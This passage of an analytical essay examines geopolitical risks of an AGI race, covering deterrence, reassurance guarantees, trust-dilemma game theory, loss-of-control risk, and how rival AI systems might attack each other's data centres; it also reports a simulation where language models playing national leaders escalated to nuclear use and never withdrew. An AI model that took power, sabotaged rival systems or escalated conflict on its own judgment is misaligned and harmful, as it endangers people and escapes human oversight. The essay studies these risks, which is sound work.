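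RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a research summary, suggests that doubts about AGI could strengthen the pressure to attack but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger. The effect probably depends on what a leader could lose by waiting. A leader who fears a bad trade deal can wait for better evidence, but one who fears extinction may doubt that it will arrive in time.

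Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another's capabilities. She therefore argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The models of Jelnov and colleagues and of Debs and Monteiro support Kreps on transparency, since a state that can observe its rival clearly has less reason to attack on suspicion, but they don't similarly support her on speed. A shorter race reduces both the time in which states can misjudge one another and the time they have to correct a mistake.

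### Can the leader reassure its rivals?

Mueller lists three ways a state can avert an attack on its AI project: make the attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer rewards for leaving the project alone. A state cannot easily threaten to retaliate against a saboteur it might never identify, and the weaker AI in the opening case has no means of retaliating.

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper describes a power shift problem, in which a sacrifice that would be large today may become trivial once a country has a decisive advantage. A country that intended to dominate the others could make the sacrifice as a gesture of goodwill, wait until it had that advantage and then break its promise. Damage to its reputation might not matter much by then. The paper also describes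 a type shift problem, in which the country's intentions change, either because new people take office or because the same people find power more tempting once they have it.

A stronger assurance, which the paper calls a foreclosure guarantee, would make domination impossible or at least very difficult. The mechanisms that might work best depend partly on technology that does not exist, but the paper also discusses measures that would need no major breakthrough, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern an AI system's behaviour. Delaney considers a similar idea, in which the AI must also block attempts to build a successor without this safeguard, but he thinks the United States might be reluctant to restrict itself so much.

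Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack if the rival is uncertain whether the other state will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's government. The overall danger is 10%. If American promises reduced the chance of such use to 20%, the overall danger would fall to 4%. That would prevent a war if China would attack only if the danger exceeded 5%. But if China were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, the same promises would leave a danger of 20%.

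Hendrycks and Khoja claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". *Demonstrating Restraint* objects that they do not consider whether a state could deliberately build that trust. The objection is reasonable when the threat is uncertain, but the paper accepts that its measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it.

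States might also hold back because they fear their own AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* identifies loss of control as a danger absent from earlier arms races, since the winner might build a system that takes power from everyone. Katzke and Futerman argue that this danger, along with the risks of war and of extreme concentration of power at home, makes the race a "trust dilemma". In a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, each state races only if it expects others to.

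Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 60 to each state, winning the race with control of the AI is worth 100, and losing control is worth 0. If a state knows its rival will show restraint, it gains by racing only when the chance of losing control is below 40%. Above 40%, it would rather show restraint too, provided it can verify that its rival is doing so.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would see the most economic growth if they cooperated, but in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, which is surprising because repetition often makes cooperation easier. Cooperation becomes possible when Root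 adds accumulating dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or misaligned AI. Root's starting point differs from Katzke and Futerman's, but they all find more room for cooperation once the AI itself is dangerous to whoever builds it.

Two AI systems would share this danger only if neither could be confident of controlling its successors, as Salib expects. If the stronger AI knew how to control its successors, it could race without fearing them, and the situation would be closer to Root's single round.

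### If the rivals were AI systems

Nuclear weapons discourage a leader that wants to keep its monopoly from attacking a laggard. They also give the laggard some hope of sabotaging the leader without suffering an overwhelming response, because the leader has to worry about escalation. Unless the weaker AI has some equivalent way to retaliate, Fearon's reassuring argument does not apply to it, and Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the risk of war may not either.

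A state is also separate from its AI project. If China destroyed an American data centre, the United States would still have its territory, government and armed forces, and could use them to retaliate or negotiate. An AI system's data centres, by contrast, contain the system itself. Destroying half of them might count as a limited attack, but the victim could not be sure that the attacker would stop there, and it would have fewer resources to respond with. The gradual escalation that MAIM relies on would be much harder to control. Even a first warning strike might destroy a small cluster like the one in the opening case.

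Several of the reasons for expecting peace depend on human leaders. Delaney thinks the United States might back down partly because its voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. He also thinks China might hesitate because attacking another country's civilian AI projects is so far outside normal behaviour. Mazarr is somewhat reassured that neither government seems to expect a sudden defeat. A self-improving AI might have none of these restraints, and it might readily believe that a rival could make a rapid leap because it had made such leaps itself. But it would also know more than any government about where such leaps tend to stall.

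In a simulation by the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, language models took the place of national leaders on both sides of a nuclear crisis. According to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, battlefield nuclear weapons appeared in about three quarters of the games, opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats, and no model withdrew. The models seemed to treat nuclear weapons more as tools for claiming territory than as a deterrent. If AI systems really reasoned like this, arguments based on human fear of nuclear war would be less reassuring.

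But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cautions against the sweeping conclusions commentators have drawn from the simulation, though it praises the design, which required models to reflect and forecast before acting. The models were playing states in an imaginary crisis, and their own survival did not depend on the result. Payne's games also began with two nuclear-armed opponents, so they did not test whether a model would attack a rival that could not yet hurt it.
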